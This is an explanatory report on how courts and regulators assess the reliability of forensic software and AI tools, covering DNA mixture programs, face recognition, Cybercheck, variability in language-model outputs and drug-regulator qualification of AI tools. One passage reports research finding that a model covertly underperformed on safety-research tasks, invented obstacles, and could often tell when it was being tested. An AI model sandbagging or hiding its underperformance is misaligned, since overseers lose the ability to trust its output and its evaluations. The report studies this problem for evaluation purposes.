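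PCAST met the developers of both programs to discuss testing. John Buckleton of STRmix agreed that testing was necessary. Mark Perlin of TrueAllele argued that his software's likelihood-ratio approach made it mathematically impossible to implicate someone wrongly. PCAST was rightly unpersuaded, because the calculation can be wrong if its assumptions about matters such as dropout are wrong. Even with perfect assumptions, up to one non-contributor in 1,000 could get a ratio of 1,000.

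### Which mixtures the tests covered

In 2016 PCAST accepted DNA analysis of samples from one person and of simple two-person mixtures. For more complex mixtures, it rejected the older method, in which examiners chose which alleles to count. It accepted probabilistic genotyping by some programs for three-person mixtures, provided the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the intact DNA and the sample contained enough DNA for the method.

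Beyond that range the published evidence was thin. The studies of four-person mixtures had tested TrueAllele on 7 and 17 distinct mixtures, and STRmix on 2 and 3. The programs' own developers had done most of the research.

TrueAllele's maker, Cybergenetics, objected that limits such as a maximum number of contributors were arbitrary for a program that studies had already validated. It pointed to its peer-reviewed publications, ten court challenges the program had survived, and its offer to let defendants test the system for free. The court rulings carry little scientific weight, because a judge can admit a program without measuring its errors. The company is right that 20% is not a natural boundary, and a program may work well at 15%. But the council was describing the range in which the programs had been shown to work, and 17 mixtures are too few to establish much.

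A murder case in upstate New York shows why the range matters. STRmix and TrueAllele gave different results on whether around 1% of the DNA in a sample came from the defendant. In August 2016 the judge excluded the DNA evidence because the validity testing was insufficient, and the defendant was later acquitted.

The later *Internal validation of STRmix* (Bright et al., 2018) covered much more of the range, pooling tests by 31 laboratories on 2,825 mixtures of three to six people. The likelihood ratios became less decisive for both contributors and non-contributors as the amount of DNA fell and the number of contributors rose. This is reassuring, because a program should give a weak answer when a sample contains little information, although STRmix's developers took part in the study.

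Butler and colleagues were more cautious in 2024. They regard probabilistic genotyping as the best available tool for these mixtures, but found that public validation data lacked the detail an outsider would need to judge the method's reliability. Some laboratories offered to show them their data privately. They declined because outsiders would then have had to trust NIST instead of the laboratory. They also found that the proficiency tests laboratories use to check their analysts consist mainly of easy samples.

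The review rightly gives no overall verdict on reliability, because a program's average performance across all mixtures is a poor guide to its performance on one faint four-person sample. A judge should ask for tests on known samples similar to the one in the case in amount of DNA, number of contributors and the proportions of their DNA.

An error rate for the software does not include contaminated swabs or mislabelled tubes, which would cause errors even if the program were perfect. PCAST considered such mistakes a much more likely source of error than a coincidental match in simple samples. German police spent years hunting a woman whose DNA had turned up at more than 40 crime scenes, but the DNA came from a worker in the factory that made the swabs.

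### Face recognition on good and bad photographs

NIST also tests face recognition programs. Developers submit their software, and the agency runs it on photographs it does not release, so the tester is independent and the cases are unseen. In a 2018 evaluation, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka found that the best programs, when searching good portrait photographs of 12 million people, missed the right person less than 0.2% of the time.

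Facial recognition makes far more errors on poor images. Crumpler (2020), of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, noted that one leading program's error rate in NIST's tests rose from 0.1% on mugshots to 9.3% on pictures of people who might be looking away from the camera or standing in shadow. Images from a shop's ceiling camera may be even worse.

These figures are for misses, which matter most to a detective who wants a lead. Defendants are more concerned with false matches. If the robber is not in the database and the program is set to return the closest faces, every face it returns is wrong, however rarely it misses people who are there. In 2019 NIST also reported that many programs wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces when comparing two photographs. A single average would hide this difference from a judge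 trying a defendant from a group with more false matches.

### Cybercheck's unexplained accuracy scores

Some tools have reached court without any useful test. Global Intelligence, a Canadian company, sold police Cybercheck, which it said could place a suspect near a crime by finding the wireless networks that the person's "cyber profile" had contacted. The company claimed that Cybercheck used public data and more than 700 algorithms. Wired's *This AI Tool Helped Convict People of Murder* (2024) identified 13 cases in which prosecutors intended to use Cybercheck reports at trial. In two Ohio murder trials, the defence did not challenge the reports and the juries convicted.

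In another Ohio case, police were investigating Phillip Mendoza for a shooting on 2 August 2020. According to his lawyer, a police employee entered the date as 20 August by mistake. Cybercheck reported, with 93.13% accuracy, that Mendoza had been at the scene on 20 August. It later produced a second report with the correct date and the same time of day, devices and accuracy figure. The company stands by both reports.

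Nobody outside the company can tell what the 93.13% accuracy score means. Its founder, Adam Mosher, testified that the system does not record where it gets its data or how it calculates each score. A score that software gives its own answer is different from an error rate, which someone has to measure by comparing many answers with the truth.

Mosher also testified that in about 2,900 searches, only one person had turned out not to be where Cybercheck said. If someone had checked all 2,900 results, the upper bound on the error rate would be below 0.2%. But about 1,900 of the searches concerned past locations, which police often cannot confirm. Like the FBI's figure of one error in 11 million, Mosher's figure counts undetected errors as correct answers.

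Police who checked the system's findings reported problems. An email provider told Ohio's Bureau of Criminal Investigation that an address in one report had never existed. An analyst in Mississippi said information about possible suspects in a missing child case was "completely false". But an Ohio prosecutor told Wired that in the cases that went to trial, some of the system's findings matched what detectives had found. This is weak evidence of accuracy if the police had already given the system a suspect's name.

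The company could have tested Cybercheck cheaply by asking it to locate a few hundred volunteers whose phones had recorded their movements, including on dates when they were somewhere else. The reliability requirement kept Cybercheck reports out only where a defence lawyer insisted on it. In Mendoza's case, prosecutors dropped the report two days before a hearing on its reliability, and he later pleaded guilty. Texas prosecutors withdrew a different report partway through a hearing, after nobody could find the printer that the suspect's profile had supposedly contacted.

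### When a sound study stops applying

Even a well-designed study can give the wrong error rate for the system that a court or agency uses. One cause is that a language model's training text may include published test questions and their answers. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on new questions but has memorised the answers to 30% of a test. It will score 86%, so its error rate will appear to be 14% when it is 20% on new questions.

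Testers can reduce the chance that a model was trained on the test material by writing new questions or using cases that arose after training ended. But keeping the new material secret conflicts with the openness that PCAST and the NIST reviewers want. A Boston University project has published 25,000 DNA profiles from known mixtures, which lets independent researchers compare programs but also lets a developer tune a program until it does well on those profiles. The best compromise is to publish each test set after using it and keep a new one secret for the next test.

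Updates can also change results. In 2015 Texas prosecutors asked laboratories to recalculate some old DNA statistics after the FBI corrected minor errors in its population data. One result went from 1 in 1.4 billion to 1 in 36. This happened because the laboratories had changed how they calculated the statistic, including how they dealt with missing alleles, not because of the FBI's corrections. The state police alone listed more than 24,000 DNA mixture cases that might need review.

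A developer does not have to repeat a whole study after every update. It can run the old and new versions on the same cases and examine any where the outputs differ. If the versions agree on all of 3,000 independent cases, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 0.1% on their rate of disagreement, and the old error rate is still a good guide for similar cases. This works only if the court or agency knows the model has changed, and a company that uses a language model over the internet may not know when its supplier changes it.

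The hardest problem to detect is a system that behaves differently in different settings. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published in November 2026, OpenAI gave its GPT-6 Astra model matched coding tasks. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when the instructions framed the work as research to make AI more capable, but about 10% when they framed it as safety research, and it did not disclose that it was doing worse work. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, which OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

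OpenAI linked the gap between Astra's output on capabilities tasks and on safety tasks to the model's ethical doubts, but did not find the exact cause. Measuring Astra only on the capabilities tasks would have overestimated its output on the safety tasks by about 60%. Nobody has shown that Astra underperforms in this way when it reviews medical studies or summarises case files, but an agency could not rule it out with a test whose instructions were very different from those the agency uses.

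Astra can also often detect when someone is testing it. Transformer, an AI publication, reports that the independent evaluator Apollo Research considered its own tests of the model less useful for this reason. This is much less of a worry for a program such as STRmix, which receives the same kind of numerical data in a test as in a real case.

To test a language model, an agency could mix cases with known answers into its ordinary work, using the same format and instructions. Neither the model nor the staff who check its output should be able to tell which cases are tests. The agency would need about 300 such cases without a mistake to show an error rate below 1%, and it would have to repeat the test whenever the model changed substantially.

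## Reproducing a result and letting others inspect it

An error rate describes how a system performs over many cases. A judge or official who relies on one result also needs to know whether the system would produce the same result again, and whether someone with reason to doubt it could check it.

### Reruns, independent repeats and other routes

People call a result reproducible if it passes any of several checks. The simplest is to run the same system on the same input again. A more demanding check is for someone with no stake in the answer to repeat the whole analysis from the original data. Another is to see whether an investigator reaches the same conclusion using a different program or none at all.

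A recent Pennsylvania gun case shows how these checks differ. Police found a handgun in a bag that also held Hunter Anderson's ID, and the state laboratory could not interpret the mixture of DNA on the gun. Cybergenetics, the maker of TrueAllele, reported a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion in favour of Anderson having contributed to the mixture. Its founder, Mark Perlin, writes in Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable* that the company ran TrueAllele five times with consistent results, then ran five publicly available programs on the same data.

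| Program | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| likeLTD, version 5.5 | 1,710 |
| Lab Retriever | 2,300 |
| LRmix | 111 million |
| likeLTD, version 6.3 | 2.56 trillion |
| TrueAllele | 11.5 trillion |
| EuroForMix | 17.2 trillion |

In Anderson's appeal, *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, Bove (2026) described the other programs' ratios as similar to TrueAllele's. All the ratios implicate Anderson, but the highest is about 10 billion times the lowest, and two versions of likeLTD differ by a factor of 1.5 billion. Much of the gap is expected, because the three programs with the lowest ratios ignore the heights of the DNA peaks and so use less information.

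The size of the ratio can still matter. If the other evidence in a case put the odds that a suspect had contributed at 1 to 1,000, a ratio of 1,710 would raise the probability to about 63%, while a ratio of 11.5 trillion would make the suspect's contribution almost certain. The odds were already much higher for Anderson because the bag held his ID, so even the lowest ratio would have hurt him.

Nobody outside Cybergenetics repeated the analysis. The defence had the chance to run TrueAllele itself and did not take it.

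Some AI tools reproduce their results almost perfectly when rerun. A locked tool such as AIM-NASH does the same arithmetic on the same liver image each time. An independent repeat is harder, because an outsider needs both the original input and the system, which its maker may refuse to share. Training a new model by the same recipe is no substitute, because its parameters would differ, and a second team could expect similar accuracy but not identical outputs. Whatever the tool, a person can usually check the result by doing the task without it. For example, a pathologist can read the slide, and a clerk can code the injury report by hand.

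A successful rerun proves the least. Horizon could have shown the same false shortfall every time a sub-postmaster printed the balance.

### Why a language model changes its answer

A language model calculates a probability for each piece of text that might come next. In a step called sampling, the software then picks one at random, favoring the more likely pieces. One different choice near the beginning can change everything that follows. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks unlikely pieces. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely piece.

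Even at a temperature of zero, a model's answers can differ between runs. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the total depends slightly on the order of the additions. Suppliers process many customers' requests together, and the grouping and the hardware can change that order. If two pieces of text are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can reverse their ranking and change the answer.

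Suppliers also update models, sometimes without notice, and withdraw them. Google withdrew Gemini 3.5 Flash while researchers were preparing the benchmark described below, and redirected requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash. The researchers had used the old model to help choose their questions but could no longer test it. A chatbot that searches the web may find different pages on different days.

| Cause | What the proponent can do | What remains |
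|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Set the temperature to zero, or run the question many times and report the spread | Zero hides how uncertain the model was |
| Rounding differences | Run a downloaded model on one machine with fixed software | Suppliers do not release most leading models |
| Silent updates | Request a dated version, not the general name | The supplier can still withdraw it |
| Withdrawal | Save the prompts, settings and outputs | Others can read the old result but not rerun it |
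| Web searches | Save the pages, or turn searching off | The model may lack facts it needs |

Saving the prompts and outputs is the easiest of these measures, and it still helps after the model is no longer available. Setting the temperature to zero is the most misleading. If a model assigns 51% probability to one answer and 49% to another, it will give the first answer nearly every time at temperature zero, and the reader will see consistent results even though the two answers were almost equally likely.

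Repeated runs show the uncertainty only if there are enough of them. Suppose a model gives one answer in 90% of runs and another in 10%. A reviewer who runs it three times has a 73% chance of seeing only the common answer, and would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the other one.

### The Copilot figures in *Matter of Weber*

A New York judge ran a small experiment of this kind in 2024. Susan Weber was the trustee of a trust for her nephew Owen, which owned a property on Cat Island in the Bahamas. She sold the property in 2022 for $485,000. Owen argued that she should have sold it much earlier and invested the money. His expert, Charles Ranson, estimated the loss by assuming that the trust had sold the property for $250,000 in 2004 and invested the money in a Vanguard index fund.

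Ranson testified that he had cross-checked his calculations with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot based on a language model. He could not remember what he had asked it, say which sources it had used, or explain how it worked.

In *Matter of Weber*, Schopf (2024) himself asked Copilot, on a court computer, what $250,000 invested in the fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth at the end of January 2021. It answered $949,070.97, which did not match Ranson's figure. Two other court computers gave $948,209.63 and a little over $951,000. Schopf accepted that the differences were not large, but thought that any variation cast doubt on Copilot's reliability as a source of evidence.

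The answers were about $2,800 apart, or 0.3%. That would be excellent agreement on a question of judgment, such as how inflamed a piece of liver is, but this was arithmetic on published prices and dividends. A spreadsheet would return the same total every time and show each step. The variation suggests that Copilot was not simply applying a fixed formula to fixed data. Even identical answers could have been wrong, and Schopf did not calculate the correct total to check them against.

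He also asked Copilot whether it was accurate and whether its calculations were reliable enough for court. Copilot recommended having experts verify them. This was sensible advice, but a chatbot's description of its own reliability is not a measurement, and neither were Cybercheck's accuracy scores.

Schopf had already rejected Ranson's figures for much larger faults, so Copilot was not the deciding factor. Ranson had calculated damages from a date more than three years before the trust owned the property, and his report ignored the money from the actual sale.

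Schopf nevertheless ruled that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that it should go through a Frye hearing. His definition of AI includes "any other computational mechanism" that simulates human intelligence, which could cover a good deal of ordinary software. Goldman argues in *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report* that no special rule was necessary. Experts already have to show their work, so they should hand over any spreadsheets or chatbot prompts they used. That duty would have been enough to catch Ranson, because he had no prompt to hand over.

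### Accuracy on one try and on sixteen

We can learn little about language models in general from three runs of one question. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured the effect of repetition on a large scale. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, in groups of four close variants. They then asked each of 18 models every question six times.

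The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of the four variants four times. On this measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%. The drop was steeper further down the ranking, with Claude Opus 5.5 falling from 91.2% to 63.0%.

If mistakes were random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The best models did better because their mistakes clustered on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and about half from questions it sometimes got right. Rerunning a question therefore reveals only the errors that a model makes inconsistently.

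An agency that uses one model to confirm another's answer could easily get the same mistake twice. In one group of questions about the positions of objects, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, though they rarely failed the other three. A person or a conventional calculation is a better way to check the answer.

These percentages are not error rates for office work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly. The study does show that an agency can't tell from a single-try score how often a model will be right every time in a long series of cases. Records should also include the settings, because Gemini 4 Carbon's score for 16 correct answers fell from 80.5% to 63.1% when the researchers switched it from high to low reasoning effort.

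*Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), a smaller study of exam marking, measured consistency and accuracy separately. Anthropic's Claude Code marked the same 15 handwritten papers twice, a week apart. The average mark shifted by only 0.18, and no paper moved by more than 2 marks. But the first set of marks differed from the human examiner's by 1.18 on average.

### What official rules ask for

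US agencies have had a workable definition of reproducibility since 2002, when the White House budget office issued guidelines on information quality. If an agency publishes influential analysis, someone else who applies the same methods to the same data should get similar results, within an acceptable degree of imprecision. The more important the information, the less imprecision is acceptable. This definition suits AI output because it requires the agency to decide in advance how much variation it can accept. An agency would not have to reject a tool over a 0.3% spread in its results if a difference that small would not affect the decision.

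In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, directing agencies to rely on science that is reproducible, transparent and open about error and uncertainty, among other qualities. Agencies must generally publish the data and models behind influential scientific information, including source code where applicable. An agency that relied on a commercial language model could not publish everything, because the supplier keeps the model private. The order makes exceptions for confidential business information, which might excuse the agency.

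Many scientists objected to the order because it lets political appointees oversee alleged violations. They feared officials would use it to discard sound research they disliked. The risk is real, because some good evidence cannot be repeated exactly. Nobody can rerun an epidemic, and researchers often cannot publish patients' records.

In July 2025, the European Commission proposed a stricter approach for drug factories in a draft Annex 22 to its manufacturing rules. The draft covers only models that are static, meaning they do not keep learning in use, and deterministic, meaning identical inputs always give identical outputs. Under the draft, manufacturers should not use other models, including generative AI and large language models, in critical applications, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. If manufacturers used these models in less critical work,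 trained staff would have to make sure the outputs were suitable.

A deterministic system can still make the same error every time, which the draft addresses separately by requiring a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. With that requirement in place, the ban on varying outputs would exclude some models that are more accurate than the permitted ones. A manufacturer could instead run such a model several times on each item and send any item with differing outputs to a person. The ban's main advantage is that an inspector can easily enforce it by rerunning a few saved inputs to check whether a system is deterministic.

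The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, and their suppliers and users must keep the logs for at least six months. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces, the log must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as policing. The six-month minimum is short for criminal cases, which often take years to reach trial.

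### Face searches in New Jersey

A murder case in New Jersey shows what can go wrong without such a log. In 2021 an informant gave Jersey City police the Instagram name of a man seen near a shooting. An officer ran the man's profile picture through a face recognition program, and police later charged Tybear Miles.

Miles asked for the 13 items that another defendant, Francisco Arteaga, had won in 2023. Police identified Arteaga as their suspect in a 2019 robbery because software matched his mugshot with grainy footage, and they had little other evidence, according to Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024). In *State v. Arteaga*, Mawla reversed a trial judge's refusal to order disclosure about the software, including its source code.

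In Miles's case, prosecutors handed over four pages that seemed to come from two searches, each listing ten possible matches. One search ranked Miles eighth, and the other listed pictures of him in the first five places. The state police had no record of any request connected with the case, so it was unclear where the results had come from. If someone had saved the images and settings, the two sides could at least have rerun both searches.

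The prosecutors argued that the search was irrelevant because they would not mention it at trial. In June 2026 the state's Supreme Court disagreed in *State v. Tybear Miles* (Fasciale, 2026) and ordered them to identify the tools they had used and explain how they had used them. This information could help Miles question the witnesses who identified him, criticise the investigation or point to another suspect. But the court refused to treat Arteaga's 13 items as a checklist for every case, and held that a decision on the source code had to wait for a fuller record.

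The court put the two requests in the right order. A defence lawyer can immediately use a ranked list with nine other faces on it, and the police can save one with almost no effort. The source code of a face recognition program would probably not explain why Miles came eighth in one search and first in another, because the program's behaviour depends mostly on parameters it learned in training.

### Two courts on TrueAllele's source code

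Source code matters more for software whose rules people wrote by hand. TrueAllele linked Corey Pickett's DNA to a revolver and a ski mask after a fatal 2017 shooting in Jersey City. His lawyers wanted the code, and Cybergenetics objected. Perlin said that secrecy protected the company from at least ten competitors, and that more than 30 validation studies and publications already covered the program's reliability. He estimated that reading its 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years.

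Cybergenetics offered to let a defence expert read the code under video surveillance, with handwritten notes only and an automatic $1 million penalty for any breach. The defence's expert replied that a rigorous inspection required running the code.

In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Appellate Division ordered access to the code under a protective order that would forbid the defence to share it. A defendant who wants the code of novel DNA software must show a particular need for it. Judges consider whether the request has a rational basis, such as expert support, how specific the request is, how to protect the company, and any other relevant facts.

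Experience with the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), a DNA program that New York City's medical examiner had used in thousands of prosecutions, influenced the court. FST had passed several validation studies, but outsiders who examined its code found that it sometimes dropped parts of the DNA from its calculation without notifying the user. The court also noted that Perlin had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies of TrueAllele.

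Prosecutors asked the court to reconsider, arguing that it had relied on incorrect information, according to Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021). STRmix (2021) likewise complained that briefs in the case had misdescribed its program. The court acknowledged that testing, not code review, had first revealed the errors in STRmix.

Five years later Anderson asked a federal court for the same code and lost. Bove reasoned that the defence could test the program because it had the algorithm, a computer running TrueAllele, about 27,000 other DNA profiles and a log of changes to the code, and that this was enough for the testing factor in *Daubert*. He added that *Daubert* "is not a criminal discovery device", so he did not treat it as giving a right to see a company's files. *Pickett* rested on New Jersey's broad disclosure rules, which partly explains the different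 outcomes.

### Is code access worth more than test access?

Reading code and running tests find different mistakes. If a fault affects one sample in 1,000, a hundred random tests would miss it about 90% of the time, but a programmer reading the code might spot the faulty line in an afternoon. FST's fault was of this type, because it appeared only when certain genetic variants in a sample were common enough. However, the programmer couldn't tell from the code how often the program was wrong on faint four-person mixtures, while a few hundred tests could give a good estimate.

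For face recognition and language models, being able to test the system is much more useful than being able to read its code, because there are few handwritten rules to read. For programs like TrueAllele, a defendant should ideally have both kinds of access. If only one is available, testing should come first, since a court mainly needs to know how often the answers are wrong. The tests must use the same version of the software that was used in the case. In *Pickett*, one group pointed out that the version in use was newer than every validation study the prosecution had cited. Either kind of access helps little if the defendant can't afford an expert.

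Software makers' strongest objection is the risk to their business, and a protective order largely addresses that risk. Companies already hand over trade secrets under such orders in lawsuits against direct competitors, who have far more reason to misuse them than a public defender does. The length of the code is a weaker objection, because a reviewer can focus on the parts that matter to the case. Inspection also does not mean the evidence will be excluded. Lemieux (2025), a New Jersey judge, held a hearing on two versions of STRmix and refused to exclude their results.

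A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing a score from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. Loomis had neither the code nor a way to test the software, and its maker treated the weight of each factor as a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence, partly because Loomis could check his answers to the program's questionnaire and the public records about him for errors. The court required future reports to warn judges about the secrecy and about doubts over the scores' accuracy, and said a score must not be the deciding factor.

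Even if the questionnaire answers are correct, the score may not follow sensibly from them. The court could have allowed a test of the formula while keeping it secret. An expert could have submitted invented questionnaires, each differing from Loomis's in a single answer, and recorded how much each change affected the score.

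## Approving an AI tool before anyone relies on it

Corey Pickett and Hunter Anderson asked different courts for the same DNA program's source code and got opposite answers, and the next defendant can raise the question again. Drug regulators can spare companies this repetition by qualifying a tool. An agency reviews the tool once for a stated context of use, and later applicants may rely on it for that use without proving again that it works.

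Any company may use a tool that the FDA has qualified, and the agency generally does not reconsider whether the tool is suitable, according to the FDA's *Drug Development Tool Qualification Programs*. Qualification is voluntary. The FDA's *Drug Development Tool (DDT) Qualification Process* explains that companies can use unqualified tools, but the staff reviewing the drug must then assess the tool too. The agency publishes its decisions with redacted reviews, so companies that were not involved in an application can still read why the FDA approved a tool.

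A single review can be slow. PathAI asked the European Medicines Agency (EMA) for advice about AIM-NASH in 2021, applied in June 2023 and received a favourable opinion in February 2025. The FDA's *Drug Development Tool Qualification Determination* (2025), a letter about a blood marker called glutamate dehydrogenase, shows that the agency took almost two years to decide after receiving the full application.

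### How PathAI tested AIM-NASH

PathAI's main study used 1,501 liver biopsies from trials of three drugs. None of those trials had supplied training data, but the 523 biopsies from a semaglutide trial apparently came from a study that PathAI had already used to check the tool before locking it. A panel of expert pathologists set a reference grade for each biopsy. Eight pathologists read the slides without the tool, with at least three reading each biopsy, and six read them with it. PathAI then measured how closely the readings with and without the tool agreed with the reference grades.

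It measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 when two sets of grades agree only as much as expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Near misses get partial credit. On the four-point fat scale, a grade that is off by one gets two-thirds of the credit for an exact match. If chance alone would give 70% of the maximum credit and a reader gets 85%, the reader is halfway from chance to perfect agreement, so kappa is 0.5.

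| Feature | Pathologist unaided | Pathologist with the tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Inflammation | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Ballooning | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Scarring | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

PathAI had to show that readings with the tool were at most 0.1 worse than unaided ones, even at the pessimistic end of the 95% confidence interval. All four features met this standard, but agreement on inflammation was only moderate even with the tool.

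The tool was also more consistent than people. When three sites scanned the same slides on the same model of scanner, its grades matched 85% to 91% of the time, depending on the feature. Pairs of pathologists reading the same slides agreed 45% to 70% of the time. Because the tool always gives the same scan the same grades, the differences in its grades came from the scanning. The European opinion therefore covers only the scanner model that PathAI tested.

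The study included few biopsies with no inflammation or no scarring (fewer than 1% each). For separating stages 0 and 1 of scarring from the later stages, the confidence interval extended to 0.129 below the performance of unaided readers, outside the 0.1 margin. Readers with the tool were about 9 percentage points better at recognising stages 2 and 3, but about 9 points worse at ruling them out. MASH trials mostly recruit patients at those stages, so a trial using the tool would probably find more eligible patients but also admit more ineligible ones.

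The reference grades were human opinions too, so the study could not show whether the tool was right when it disagreed with the panel. The developers' paper, *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials*, instead compared AIM-NASH's scores with patient outcomes and found that they predicted how long patients with advanced scarring went before their disease progressed. But these were finer, continuous scores, and the European opinion covers only the standard grades.

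### What the pathologist still decides

The FDA says that the pathologists who review the slides remain fully responsible for the final interpretation, and the European Medicines Agency describes the tool as a supplement to a pathologist, not a substitute. The tool lets one pathologist do work that a panel of two or three used to do.

The procedure that PathAI proposed and the EMA accepted limits when a pathologist can change the tool's score. A pathologist whose own score is within one grade of the tool's accepts the tool's score. If the gap is two grades or more, a second pathologist reviews the slide, and if the two pathologists cannot agree, the first pathologist's score stands. In the study, pathologists differed from the tool by one grade in 15% to 22% of cases and by two grades in fewer than 2%.

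The rule is meant to keep pathologists' individual habits from affecting the scores. But the pathologist usually accepts the tool's score when the two differ by one stage, and drug trials often count a one-stage improvement in scarring as a success, so these differences can decide whether a patient counts as improved. The tool alone also did almost as well as the tool with a pathologist, which could reflect good scores, deference to the tool or this rule. The human check therefore serves mainly to catch gross errors, damaged samples and signs of other diseases.

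The EMA advised drug companies to check whether their drug's effect changes if they keep the tool's scores even where pathologists reject them. PathAI had also used the tool to rescore several finished trials without any pathologist. In a trial of resmetirom, the tool's scores showed that MASH had resolved without worse scarring in 26% of treated patients and 7% of those on placebo, while the trial pathologist's readings showed 25% and 6%. In a trial of pegbelfermin, the tool's scores showed a statistically significant benefit that the pathologist's readings had not. The tool may have removed noise that had hidden a real effect, but one trial cannot rule out chance.

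### When a tool's mistakes cancel out

Randomised trials give some protection against an imperfect measuring tool. Suppose that 40% of patients on a drug and 20% on placebo truly improve, and that the tool detects 80% of real improvements but wrongly reports improvement in 10% of the other patients. It would report improvement in 38% of the drug group and 24% of the placebo group, understating the drug's benefit as 14 percentage points instead of 20. If the drug did nothing, and 20% of each group improved, the tool would report 24% in both groups and so would not show a false benefit.

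This holds only if the tool makes mistakes at the same rate in both groups. Suppose the useless drug changes how liver tissue looks without healing it, and the tool's false positive rate among treated patients rises to 20%. The tool would then report improvement in 32% of the drug group and 24% of the placebo group, a false benefit. Keeping readers unaware of who took the drug would not help, because the difference is in the tissue. PathAI tested the tool on samples from several types of drug, which reduces the risk, but the tool might need a separate check for a drug that works in a new way.

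PROCOVA, short for prognostic covariate adjustment, gives stronger protection. Unlearn, a San Francisco company, developed it, and the EMA qualified it in 2022 for later-stage trials whose outcomes are measured on a continuous scale. A model trained on past patients forecasts how each new participant would fare on placebo, using only information collected before treatment starts. The company then randomises participants as usual, runs the trial, and includes the forecasts in the final analysis. The method's effect estimate is:

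(average outcome on the drug − average outcome on placebo) − *b* × (average forecast for the drug group − average forecast for the placebo group)

Here *b* is how much outcomes rise for each extra point of forecast, which the statistician estimates from the trial itself. Suppose the drug group scores 4 points higher than the placebo group at the end, but its forecasts were already 2 points higher because chance put healthier people in it. If *b* is 0.5, the adjusted effect is 4 − 0.5 × 2, or 3 points.

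The forecasts reduce the number of patients a trial needs because they explain some of the variation in outcomes between patients. If the correlation between forecast and outcome is *r*, the forecast explains a share *r*² of that variation, and the required sample is proportional to the remaining share, 1 − *r*². A trial that would need 400 patients without forecasts therefore needs about 300 when the correlation is 0.5 and about 364 when it is 0.3.

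The advertised saving can be too high, because statisticians already adjust for simple facts such as how ill each patient was at the start. If those facts alone have a correlation of 0.4 with the outcome, the trial needs 336 patients. Adding a forecast that raises the correlation to 0.5 reduces that to 300, a saving of 36 patients rather than the advertised 100.

A bad forecast does not bias the result, because randomisation gives both groups the same forecasts on average. If the model is too optimistic by 10 points for everyone, the error cancels when the formula subtracts one group's average from the other's. If the forecasts are random numbers, *b* is close to zero and the adjustment does almost nothing. Estimating *b* from the trial's own data can introduce a slight bias, which shrinks as the trial grows and is negligible with hundreds of patients.

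A bad forecast makes the trial's estimate of the drug's effect less precise. Suppose a company enrols 300 patients, expecting a correlation of 0.5 between forecast and actual outcomes and an 80% chance of detecting the drug's effect. If the correlation turns out to be 0.2, that chance falls to about 70%. The company is more likely to miss a drug that works, but no more likely to win approval for one that does not. It bears much of that loss itself, so it has a reason to forecast carefully.

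The protection disappears if the model uses information from after treatment began. A scan taken in week four might already show the drug working, and adjusting for it would remove part of the effect the trial is meant to measure. The company should also lock the model and specify the analysis before it sees any outcomes.

Replacing placebo patients with forecasts is far riskier than using forecasts as PROCOVA does. If a model predicts that untreated patients will lose 10 points when they would really lose 8, a useless drug appears to save 2 points, because patients taking it also lose 8. Enrolling more patients doesn't remove this error. Both approaches could use the same model, so an agency that approves a model needs to say how the analysis may use its output. Statisticians use prediction-powered inference, a method related to PROCOVA, to correct survey estimates.

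The EMA calls its AIM-NASH opinion the first on a method based on AI, even though the PROCOVA opinion is older. This is probably because the PROCOVA opinion approved a statistical procedure, which stays valid whichever model makes the forecasts. For AIM-NASH, the agency had to judge the accuracy of one particular model.

### Two predictions in place of a laboratory test

Drug regulators accepted computer predictions before the current wave of AI. In 2014, the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on technical guidelines, adopted M7, a guideline on impurities. These are traces of other chemicals that manufacturing leaves in a medicine, and some can cause cancer by damaging DNA. The usual laboratory check is the Ames test, which exposes bacteria to a chemical and counts how many mutate.

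Under M7, a company can first run two programs that predict the Ames test result from the chemical's structure. One must apply rules written by experts, such as rules about groups of atoms known to react with DNA, and the other must be a statistical model fitted to past test results. If neither program raises an alert, the company may treat the impurity as non-mutagenic without a laboratory test. If either does, the company can keep the impurity below a very low limit or run the Ames test, and a negative Ames result overrides the prediction. An expert may also review the predictions, especially when they conflict.

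M7 requires complementary methods because two similar programs tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each program misses 20% of mutagenic chemicals and wrongly flags 15% of harmless ones. If their errors were independent, together they would miss 4% of mutagenic chemicals but wrongly flag about 28% of harmless ones. Real programs draw on many of the same published experiments, so the pair's miss rate would probably be between 4% and 20%.

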